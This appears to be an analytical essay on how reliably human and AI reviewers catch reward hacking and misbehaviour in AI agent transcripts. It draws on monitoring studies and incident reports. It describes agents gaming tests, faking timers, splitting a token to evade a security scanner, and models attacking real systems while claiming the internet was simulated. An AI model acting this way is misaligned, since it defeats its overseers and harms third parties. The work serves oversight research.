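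Researchers in scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, work on the second option by looking for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work those people could not judge alone. For example, a reviewer might get an AI assistant that points out possible flaws, or listen to two models argue for opposite conclusions. This help is meant to raise sensitivity. It does not help with transcripts that nobody opens, and the reviewer has to be able to tell a real flaw from one the assistant made up.

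A fault can also be hard to see because it is spread over several steps. In another incident that OpenAI describes, its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable on its own even when the whole sequence is not. A reader who saw only the code that joined the pieces could have taken it for routine text processing.

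In this case, the model's reasoning and its comments to the user both included the aim of getting around the scanner, so a person who read those passages would have easily recognized it. The incident therefore supports the conspicuousness argument as long as models write down what they are doing. If a model took the same steps without comment, the reader would have to work out their purpose.

Recognising a fault may take less skill than doing the work. Kirgis and colleagues say that a language model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent grader, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. The same probably applies to human reviewers when the fault is a single act, such as copying an answer file. The argument is less convincing for the medical analysis, where the reader has to understand the method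 about as well as the agent does.

### Machines read everything and people check the flags

CAISI took this approach with its tool for finding cheating, because it had evaluated too many models on too many tests for people to review every transcript. The tool's language models follow instructions that list the known ways to cheat on each test, with examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for any other kind of cheating. People then validated each instance of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

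*SWE-Marathon* (2026) used a similar procedure to audit 1,300 runs by agents on 20 very long programming tasks. With the help of a language model, the audit gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 meant honest work, and about 0.3 meant the agent had taken a first step towards cheating, such as probing the grader. A score of 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate bypass. A graded score lets reviewers start with the highest-scoring runs and decide how far down the list to read.

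The approach can also find faults in the tests themselves. Kirgis and colleagues applied it to τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can handle airline customers according to a written policy. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and used these patterns to write instructions for two language models. The models read the transcripts and judged whether each result should have counted as correct, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities. Removing them raised the average share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

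Developers do the same during training. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning, actions and final outputs of a reasoning model training on programming tasks, and found it effective at flagging reward hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much larger system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

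The main argument for machine screening is that a machine can read every transcript. A team that reads 0.1% of transcripts and recognises half of the hacks it reads has a 0.05% chance of catching a particular bad transcript. A machine that reads everything and also recognises half has a 50% chance, provided that people uphold its correct flags. Even a machine that recognises only one hack in a hundred would have a 1% chance, 20 times that of the human team. The advantage is greatest for events that happen only once, because the recurrence argument does not apply to them.

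The sampling rate rises to nearly 1 only if the machine reads everything. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover all training and other runs in which models used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped in that incident. For a run outside the monitoring system, f is zero, and the quality of the monitor makes no difference. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic also expanded its monitoring, to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, while some high-risk training environments stayed paused until people could review them.

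Human reviewers may still miss problems even when every transcript is screened. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, expect AI flagging to work better than human monitoring at scale, but point out that somebody has to review the flags. They compare this with cybersecurity, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. Flags can also be hard to judge. If a bank's agent rejects a new client, the reviewer needs banking expertise to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory.

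Kirgis and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that machine readers also have to be evaluated, which raises the original problem again. They reply that even imperfect log analysis provides a valuable signal at reasonable cost. That is a good reason to use machine readers, but it does not justify treating a transcript as harmless because a machine did not flag it.

### The facts in dispute

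Much of the disagreement is about quantities that researchers can measure, the most important being s, the share of hacks that readers recognise when they open the transcripts containing them. A small sample is enough to discover anything that recurs thousands of times if readers recognise half of the hacks they open, but not if they recognise one in a hundred. In the second case, a team would gain more from using better readers than from reviewing more transcripts.

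A single measurement would not settle this, because s may vary. Readers who do well on short transcripts with obvious hacks may do worse on long ones, or when hacks are so rare that they stop expecting any. Sensitivity may also fall as models improve, which would make last year's figure too high for this year's model.

The recurrence argument also depends on whether misses are independent. In the example with 10,000 bad transcripts, the team opens ten of them on average, and the 99% figure is based on ten separate chances to recognise the hack. If a reader who excuses the hack once excuses it every time, the ten transcripts amount to one chance, and the probability of catching it is about 50%.

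For machine screening, the corresponding unknown is the machine's sensitivity at a false positive rate low enough for people to check its flags. Which hacks it misses also matters, because a monitor that detects the hacks people overlook adds more to a review than an equally sensitive monitor that misses those hacks too.

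## How often reviewers miss what a transcript shows

A review team can measure its sensitivity s in three common ways. It can plant known cases among ordinary transcripts, re-read a sample of what the first reviewer cleared, or ask a second person to label the same transcripts without seeing the first labels. All three can overestimate s.

### Planting known cases

To test a reviewer directly, a team can mix transcripts known to contain misbehaviour into the reviewer's normal work and count how many the reviewer reports. If the reviewer reports 14 out of 20, the estimate of s is 0.7, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.46 to 0.88. With 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 0.63 to 0.76.

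The result also depends on where the planted cases come from. METR faced this problem when building MALT, its collection of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts. METR employees and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them and found problematic behaviour in 1,676. Only 171 of those runs arose naturally. METR produced the other 1,505, about 90%, by instructing a model to underperform, for example by sabotaging its own solution or refusing certain tasks.

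The model often wrote in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task, which would have made the transcript easy to identify. METR therefore had a second model edit the reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Even the edited sentence makes a transcript easy to catch. METR says its prompted examples are often obvious and warns that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. A reviewer who catches nine in ten prompted cases could do much worse on unprompted ones.

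Planted cases can also differ in kind from the ones reviewers need to catch. METR had little success prompting models to reward hack, and none of its 1,505 prompted runs is a reward hack. A team could plant naturally occurring hacks instead, but someone has to find them first. METR found its own by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using automated classification. These methods are less likely to find a hack with an ordinary score and no telltale words, which a reviewer would probably also find harder to spot.

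The estimate of s can also be too low if an expert designs planted cases that are harder to catch than anything the model does by itself. Planted sets also can't include tricks that nobody on the team has thought of.

### Re-reading what the first reviewer cleared

Re-reading avoids artificial cases, but its accuracy depends on the second reader. Suppose a team reads 10,000 transcripts, 500 of which contain hacks, and reports 250 of those 500. A second reader then takes a random 1,000 of the 9,750 transcripts the team cleared. About 26 of these contain hacks. If the second reader finds them all, the team will correctly estimate that it missed about 250 hacks and that s is 0.5.

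If the second reader also recognises only half of the hacks, they find 13 in the re-reading. The team then estimates that it missed about 127 hacks and that its sensitivity, s, is 0.66. If the second reader misses exactly the same hacks as the first, they find none, and the team concludes that its sensitivity is perfect.

Re-reading also takes a lot of work when hacks are rare. With a prevalence of 0.1% and s = 0.5, only about 1 in 2,000 cleared transcripts contains a missed hack. Even a perfect second reader would need to re-read about 6,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one.

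*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check a screening rule. The researchers collected 173,561 transcripts of a small language model solving programming problems. An AI judge labelled the runs that passed the visible tests or changed the test file, and the researchers initially treated most of the rest as harmless. When the judge read a random 1,000 of these unread runs, it found 104 shortcuts. In 99 of them, the agent had emptied or gutted the test file and submitted no solution. The judge had not read these runs earlier because a filter skipped very short solutions.

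The researchers then had the judge read all 4,292 runs of this kind, and 95.5% were shortcuts. The other 901 runs in the sample contained only five. At that rate, about 200 shortcuts remain among the 36,661 runs the judge has not read. The result shows that misses can come mostly from one blind spot, in which case a small amount of re-reading can reveal a problem that affects thousands of transcripts. It does not give a human miss rate, because no person cleared these runs.

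MALT also includes unread transcripts, and METR estimates that about 6% of their 8,229 unreviewed labels are wrong. METR presumed these runs harmless because it had neither detected misbehaviour in them nor told the agent to misbehave. It based the estimate on the runs that people did review. An error rate of 6% would mean roughly 490 mislabelled runs, nearly three times the 171 natural cases of misbehaviour that METR confirmed.

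The 6% estimates how many problematic runs METR's searches missed. It is not a reviewer's miss rate, because no reviewer read these runs. If METR confirmed 171 natural cases and about 490 remain, it has found only about a quarter of them, not 94%.

Even that fraction is very rough. MALT's labels include mild behaviour, such as giving up on a task early, and METR warns that biases in how it selected runs make its counts a poor guide to how common each behaviour is. The estimate also extrapolates from some models to others. Of the 1,014 harmless runs that people reviewed, 988 came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but these two models account for only four of the 8,229 unreviewed runs.

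Some studies use human reviewers mainly to check what machines have flagged. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 programming contest problems, in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. A person reviewed a run if any of five AI judges flagged it, if it failed hidden tests after passing the visible ones, or if the agent had changed the test files. The researchers also reviewed solutions that one judge considered heuristic but passed every test. This came to 27 cases. They spot-checked some of the remaining runs and assumed the rest were legitimate, because reading them all was not feasible.

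This procedure is good at removing false alarms, but it gives only a lower bound on how often the agents cheated. It also doesn't measure how often people miss reward hacks, because they mostly read runs that a machine had already flagged. Gabor and colleagues consider it unlikely that an illegitimate solution would pass all the tests and also evade the AI judge. However, three solutions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed both the visible and the hidden tests with a shortcut that does not solve the problem in general, which leaves only the judge to catch solutions like these.

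### Labelling the same transcripts blind

In blind relabelling, a second reader labels transcripts without knowing what the first reader decided. Jiang and colleagues had a human annotator, who was not an author, label 305 transcripts this way using written guidelines. The annotator used a language model to help read the code but made every final decision.

The annotator agreed with 97.0% of the existing labels on whether a run contained a shortcut. Cohen's kappa was 0.94, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The sample included 30 runs that a rule had labelled harmless without any judge reading them, and the annotator confirmed all 30 labels.

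We can estimate human sensitivity from these figures. In the existing labels, 165 of the 305 runs are shortcuts, and the annotator disagreed about seven of these. The AI judge was wrong about two of the seven, because the program always printed the same output but that output was correct for every input. In the other five, the agent had made the test file invalid or altered its expected answers, and the annotator did not count this as a shortcut. If the existing labels are right about these five, the annotator missed 5 of 163 shortcuts, a sensitivity of about 97%.

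This is probably close to the best a person can do, because the conditions were favourable. Each run had at most three turns of up to 600 tokens, whereas the median HackBench transcript has over a million characters. More than half of the sampled runs contained shortcuts, so the annotator had good reason to expect them. The five misses also seem to come from different ideas of what counts as a shortcut, which better guidelines could correct.

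Agreement also doesn't measure accuracy, because two readers who overlook the same hack still count as agreeing. An annotator who reads code with the help of a language model may miss some of the same hacks as an AI judge, even without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement on the kind of shortcut a run contained was lower, at 78.5%. Most of these disagreements were between similar categories, such as storing the expected outputs and writing special cases for visible inputs.

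### Experiments on people judging AI output

Two experiments from 2024 tested people on AI output much shorter than a long agent transcript. In the first, reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. CriticGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to criticise code, caught more of the bugs than people paid to review code did.

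CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors when it reviewed ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless, so people had missed errors in their ordinary work as well as in a test. The model sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and compared their judgements with the known solutions. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people that its answers were correct but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a text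 and 18 points for programming problems.

If people reward answers that look right, training also reinforces the mistakes they fail to notice. A team's sensitivity can therefore fall during training even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

Reviewers can also do badly with plenty of time and help. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual human audits missed 74% of the planted flaws, and that 48% of the flaws were missed by every one of the three to six auditors who read the transcript.

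### Hacks that look like ordinary work

Subtle reward hacks are hard to recognise partly because honest programmers also take shortcuts. In one EvilGenie run, Claude Code wrote a program that computed the answer for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. It wrote in a code comment that larger inputs were too slow to compute and that the answer for most of them was probably 0. A reviewer could see this as an attempt to pass the tests without solving the problem, or as the best the agent could do in the ten minutes it had.

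Gabor and colleagues call such programs heuristic solutions and classify them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, Claude Code stored expected answers in about 2% of its runs and submitted heuristic solutions in about 21%. Two reviewers could both read and understand every line, and one would report 3 cases by counting only the stored answers while the other would report 33 by also counting the heuristic solutions.

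Legitimate code can look suspicious too. One AI judge applied the label "heuristic" to a program with a parameter that, according to a comment, the agent had optimised for performance. The program was correct for any parameter value above a threshold, and the parameter affected only a performance trade-off. A reviewer has to understand the algorithm to establish this, which takes much longer than looking for a stored answer.

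Reviewers also need a rule for attempts that fail or that the agent abandons. *BenchShield* notes that benchmarks differ on whether a failed attempt counts as reward hacking, and on whether an honest solution counts if the agent tried to cheat first. METR labels attempts whether or not they succeed. So do Jiang and colleagues, who found that about 7% of failed runs in one part of their dataset contained unsuccessful attempts to store or special-case answers. A reviewer who reads only successful runs will miss all of these. A team has to decide what counts as a hack before it measures s, or it will partly be measuring how much its reviewers disagree about the definition.

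An agent's description of its work can also make a hack look harmless. METR describes a run in which the agent had to make a program faster. The agent changed the clock that the scoring program used, so that only a thousandth of the real time appeared to pass, and described this in a comment as a "performance trick". It also made real improvements to the program. An AI monitor gave the run a score of 0 for cheating and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without manipulating any timers. In the same comment, the agent wrote that the change affected the time "seen by the scorer", so a person who read that line carefully would probably have caught the hack. But a reader who has just seen several real speed improvements may assume the next change is another.

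Hacks often come after a stretch of honest work. In the transcripts the BenchShield researchers studied, the median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%.

### When the deciding evidence is outside the transcript

Some hacks are hard to recognise because the transcript does not contain the evidence needed to identify them. One EvilGenie problem asks for any pair of whole numbers that meets certain conditions. For one input, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). A program that prints this pair gives a valid answer to the problem as stated, so only someone who knows what the test expects can tell that the agent probably copied it.

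Gabor and colleagues gave AI judges the problem and the final program but not the test cases. GPT-5 missed two hacks, both on problems where one of the tests was wrong. The agent had written code to match the wrong test, which may have looked like an honest mistake to a judge who could not see the test.

The BenchShield researchers tested what a reader can work out from a transcript alone. They had collected 456 transcripts from three public benchmarks. Three people had independently reviewed each one, with access to the agent's actions, the task files and the grader's records. The researchers gave a language model the task description, the transcript and the outcome of the run, but not the grader's records. The model judged a sample of 40 transcripts from 26 tasks, some hacked and some harmless, reading each one three times.

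By a majority of its three readings, the model missed 65% of the hacked runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the harmless ones. Its average accuracy was 36%, worse than a coin toss, because it flagged harmless runs more often than hacked ones. BenchShield's own system, which also uses records from the grading system, was right in 96% of the cases it decided, but it was tested on a different set of runs and gave no verdict on about one in eight.

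The 65% miss rate is for a language model, not a human reviewer. A person given the same material would lack the same evidence, but might interpret what was there better or worse. The test was also small, and the researchers ran it to show that their own system was needed. Other language models have done much better from transcripts alone. In METR's tests on MALT, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the problematic runs at a false positive rate of 5%.

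The two datasets may contain different kinds of hacks. METR's reviewers mostly labelled what they could see in a run, while BenchShield's annotators could also use evidence from outside it. If people create a test set by reading transcripts, it will contain few hacks that transcripts do not reveal, so both human reviewers and monitors tested on it will appear more sensitive than they are.

In one of BenchShield's examples, an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One run did this from the records. Another downloaded the hidden answers from a public website, converted them into the required format, and received the same reward. The second transcript shows the download, but a reviewer has to know what the files contained to recognize the cheating.

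In the second example, the agent had to write a program that grades answers to math problems. The program it submitted looked inside the software testing it to find the expected verdict. During the run, the agent only wrote files in its own workspace, as the task required. The cheating happened only when the benchmark ran the program, after the transcript had ended. A reviewer could have caught it by reading the submitted code and working out what it would do later, but not by looking for a forbidden action.

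### How Anthropic changed its reading of its own incidents

Reviewers can also see the relevant passages and still draw the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

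At the time, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to operational failures" than to misaligned behaviour. In their written reasoning, the models regularly called the real internet a simulation, and Anthropic took this to mean that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

Some of the evidence against this reading was already public in the summer. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test*, the model first reasoned that uploading such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar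 showed 2026.

Anthropic revised its reading in a second analysis, which Kumari dates to 9 September in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic now believes that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their task. It writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

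Anthropic reached the new conclusion by reading the reasoning more thoroughly and running experiments. It edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the transcript. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have changed the model's behaviour more.

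Anthropic also showed individual tool outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the reasoning that came before them. These copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident.

The July explanation also fitted the other two incidents imperfectly. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The third model, an internal research model, spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. It stopped the attack when it later realised its mistake, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases. A reviewer who saw only the original transcript could not have known that the model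 had stopped partly by luck.

Radiologists would call this a decision error, because Anthropic had found the transcripts and recognised that something serious had happened, but misjudged why. It counts as a miss if the review was meant to find misaligned behaviour, but not if it was meant to find unauthorised access. The July review caught three incidents of unauthorised access, though its search missed the transcripts containing a fourth, which Anthropic found later. One team can therefore have very different sensitivities for two questions about the same transcript.

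The revised reading could still be wrong in places. Anthropic describes its evidence from the models' internal activity as weak, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. But a later case supports the revised reading. Kumari reports that the UK AI Security Institute investigated another attack by Mythos 5, on a real software project. The institute found that the model kept going after being told its target was a real person unconnected to the test, and that its reasoning often treated real targets as simulated to justify what it did.

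A model's reasoning can mislead automated readers in the same way. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that no real harm was occurring. Separate copies of the model judged the tool outputs more accurately without the earlier reasoning. Human reviewers might therefore also do better if they look first at what happened and then at the agent's account of it, though Anthropic did not test this on people.

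## Long logs, skimming and rare targets

The human annotator with the highest sensitivity in the previous section, about 97%, read programming runs of at most three turns, and more than half of those runs contained shortcuts. Agent logs are often much longer, and few may contain anything to find. If either difference makes people miss more, a team that measures s on short transcripts with many hacks will trust its reviews too much.

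### How long a run takes to read

*SearchAuditor* (2026) examines agents that search for information over many steps. Failed runs in the paper average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens. Reading one would take about 3.4 hours, assuming that a token is about three quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, both rough figures for ordinary prose. On the same assumptions, and with four characters to a token, the median HackBench transcript would take about 13 hours. Much of a log is code and tool output, which people may read more slowly than prose or skip altogether.

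The seven runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems were longer still, each involving roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model, according to Anthropic. Reading the record of a run could take more or less time. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. A person who spent half an hour on each transcript would need about 39 years of full-time work.

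For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators went through failed runs by teams of AI agents and marked the agent and the step responsible. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels. As well as reading the logs, they had to visit the websites where an agent had failed to find something, to establish whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

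Even so, these runs were short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives their median length as 32.5 steps for hand-designed teams and 10 steps for algorithm-generated teams. The median HackBench transcript has 264 commands.

Annotators tend to get help with longer runs. *SearchAuditor* calls unguided reading from end to end "prohibitively slow", so a language model first proposed passages that might contain the error, and annotators checked, corrected or rejected its proposals. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. A language model drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run in full. The two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label. But the draft may have steered both towards the same answer, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well people read without a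 draft.

These annotators also had an advantage over reviewers looking for misbehaviour, because they knew that the run had failed and only had to find out where. A reviewer has to decide whether there is anything to find, and may still be unsure after reading a 13-hour log to the end.

### Dividing a fixed number of reading hours

A team with a limited number of hours can read a few transcripts thoroughly or skim many. Suppose each transcript takes t minutes of reading and c minutes of overhead, such as opening the log, finding the task instructions and writing down a verdict. With a budget of B minutes, the team gets through B / (t + c) transcripts. Its sensitivity s(t) depends on the reading time, so its effective sample size is

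B × s(t) / (t + c)

The budget only scales the result, so the best reading time is the t that maximises s(t) / (t + c), the sensitivity per minute spent.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let the sensitivity be s(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−t/30)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 0.8. The overhead is 10 minutes and the budget is 100 hours.

| Minutes of reading per transcript | Transcripts read | Sensitivity | Effective sample size |
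|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.23 | 68 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.39 | 78 |
| 30 | 150 | 0.51 | 76 |
| 60 | 86 | 0.69 | 59 |

The best reading time is about 22 minutes per transcript, but anything between 15 and 30 minutes gives an effective sample within about 3% of the maximum. A reader who takes an hour recognises far more of the hacks in each transcript but reads so few transcripts that the review is worse overall.

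If overhead falls to 2 minutes, the best reading time drops to about 10 minutes, because moving on to the next transcript takes almost no time. If overhead rises to 30 minutes, for example because the reviewer has to learn how each task's grader works, the best reading time is about 34 minutes.

The curve relating sensitivity to reading time is the doubtful part, because 22 minutes at normal reading speed covers less than 3% of the median HackBench transcript. A reviewer who reads so little can reach a sensitivity of 0.4 only by knowing where to look. A team can measure its own curve by giving reviewers planted cases with different time limits. The planted cases should be in logs as long as the ones the team normally reviews.

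### What a skim cannot find

The calculation also assumes that every hack becomes steadily easier to recognise with each minute of reading. But an agent might copy a results file in its first hour, rename it, and five hours later submit numbers from it as its own measurements. Copying a file and submitting numbers are both normal, so only a reader who has followed the whole run can connect the two steps.

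For a hack like this, sensitivity is close to zero until the reader has understood the entire log. In the invented example, suppose reviewers recognise 60% of these hidden hacks if they spend two hours on a transcript, and none if they spend less. The team that reads 200 transcripts for 20 minutes each then has an effective sample of zero for hidden hacks. If it spends two hours on each, it can read only 46, but its effective sample for hidden hacks rises to 28. Its effective sample for ordinary hacks falls from 78 to 36.

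A team that looks only at average sensitivity will choose to skim. If nine in ten hacks in its test set are ordinary, skimming gives an average effective sample of 70, compared with 35 for thorough reading. But skimming has no chance of catching the other tenth of the hacks, and the average doesn't show this.

This also limits what the team can conclude if it finds nothing. If it skims 200 transcripts and finds no hacks, the 95% upper bound on the prevalence of ordinary hacks is a little under 4%, but there is no bound on hidden ones. If it instead reads 46 transcripts thoroughly and finds none, the bound on hidden hacks is roughly 10%. The team could also divide its hours equally between skimming and thorough reading, which gives an effective sample of 57 for ordinary hacks and 14 for hidden ones. That seems better than using only one method if the team does not know which kind of hack it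 faces.

### The low-prevalence effect

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This suggests that sensitivity depends on how common the hacks are, although the calculations so far have assumed that it does not.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to report whether images of overlapping, partly transparent objects contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "no" gradually search for less time, until they give up before they would normally have found the target.

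Other researchers have since found the effect in many visual tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions among them. The size of the effect varies. *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* (Kunar, Rich and Wolfe, 2010) puts the typical miss rate at 30–40% when targets appear in 1–2% of images.

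Targets do not have to be that rare for people to miss them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion before each block of pictures.

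### Would people correct their misses?

Some of these misses may be keypress errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people who have pressed "no" hundreds of times in a row sometimes see the target and press "no" anyway. They had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

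| Images with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people who could correct themselves missed about as many targets at first, 27% in the rarest condition, but then reversed many of those answers. With corrections, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. People without a correction key also slowed down after a miss, although nobody told them about it, which suggests that they often knew they had missed a target.

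Two other findings suggest that haste is not the whole explanation. Wolfe and his colleagues penalised people for answering too quickly, which slowed them down, but they still missed many of the rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that the penalties gave people a second task, keeping track of time, and that some may have just started searching later. The other finding comes from a simulated baggage search in which 98% of bags contained a target. According to the abstract quoted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people made more false alarms than usual, but their frequent "yes" answers were no faster. If fast, habitual answers had caused the errors, those answers should have sped up.

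For transcript review, Fleck and Mitroff's result is mostly reassuring about misses caused by reflexive responses. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a log and writes a verdict is unlikely to write "harmless" by reflex after seeing a hack, and can reopen the log if doubts arise. Misses caused by a change in how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting something are harder to dismiss.

### A stricter threshold for reporting

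Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's ability to tell targets from other things from the amount of evidence the person requires before reporting one. Suppose we can express how suspicious each transcript seems to the reviewer as a score. Harmless transcripts score 0 on average and bad ones score higher. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the measure of ability. The reviewer reports every transcript that scores above some threshold.

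If d′ is 2 and the threshold is 1, halfway between the two averages, the reviewer reports 84% of bad transcripts and 16% of harmless ones. If the threshold rises to 2, the reviewer reports 50% of bad transcripts and 2% of harmless ones. The reviewer is as good as before at telling the two apart, but s has fallen from 0.84 to 0.5.

In 10,000 transcripts that include 10 hacks, a reviewer using the lower threshold catches about 8 hacks and raises nearly 1,600 false alarms. With the higher threshold, the reviewer catches 5 and raises about 230. A reviewer whose colleagues have to recheck every flag will feel some pressure to move to the higher threshold.

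The theory also gives the threshold that leads to the fewest mistakes overall:

threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a d′ of 2, the threshold that gives the most correct judgements is 1 when half of the transcripts are bad, 2 when about 12% are, and 3.3 when 1% are. At 3.3, the reviewer catches only about one bad transcript in ten, so a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will overlook most rare misbehaviour. This is the wrong aim when a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the best threshold at a prevalence of 1% goes back to 1. Telling reviewers how many false alarms the team will accept for each hack it catches may therefore help more than telling them to be careful.

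Fleck and Mitroff's averages for people who could not correct themselves closely fit a threshold shift. As targets became rarer, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% while misses rose, and d′ works out at about 3.7 in all three conditions. This estimate is rough because there were so few false alarms. With so few, a habit of pressing "no" can also look the same in the totals as a stricter threshold, so the totals alone cannot show which caused the misses.

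Rarity can also make people less strict. In experiments on "prevalence-induced concept change", people started to count borderline cases as targets as targets became rarer. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, examines the role of feedback in these opposite results. Transcript reviewers seldom learn what they missed, and a reviewer who no longer sees blatant hacks might well begin to report mild shortcuts. But a lack of feedback does not reliably prevent misses, since Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and their participants still missed more of the targets when they were rare.

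### Evidence from clinics and checkpoints

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would matter much in radiology, where people look at an image for 30 to 90 seconds rather than the few seconds typical in the laboratory. They cited a large study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. However, that study measured how well radiologists could tell diseased from healthy cases, which a threshold shift does not change. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way consistent with such a shift.

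Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

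The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible in the images.

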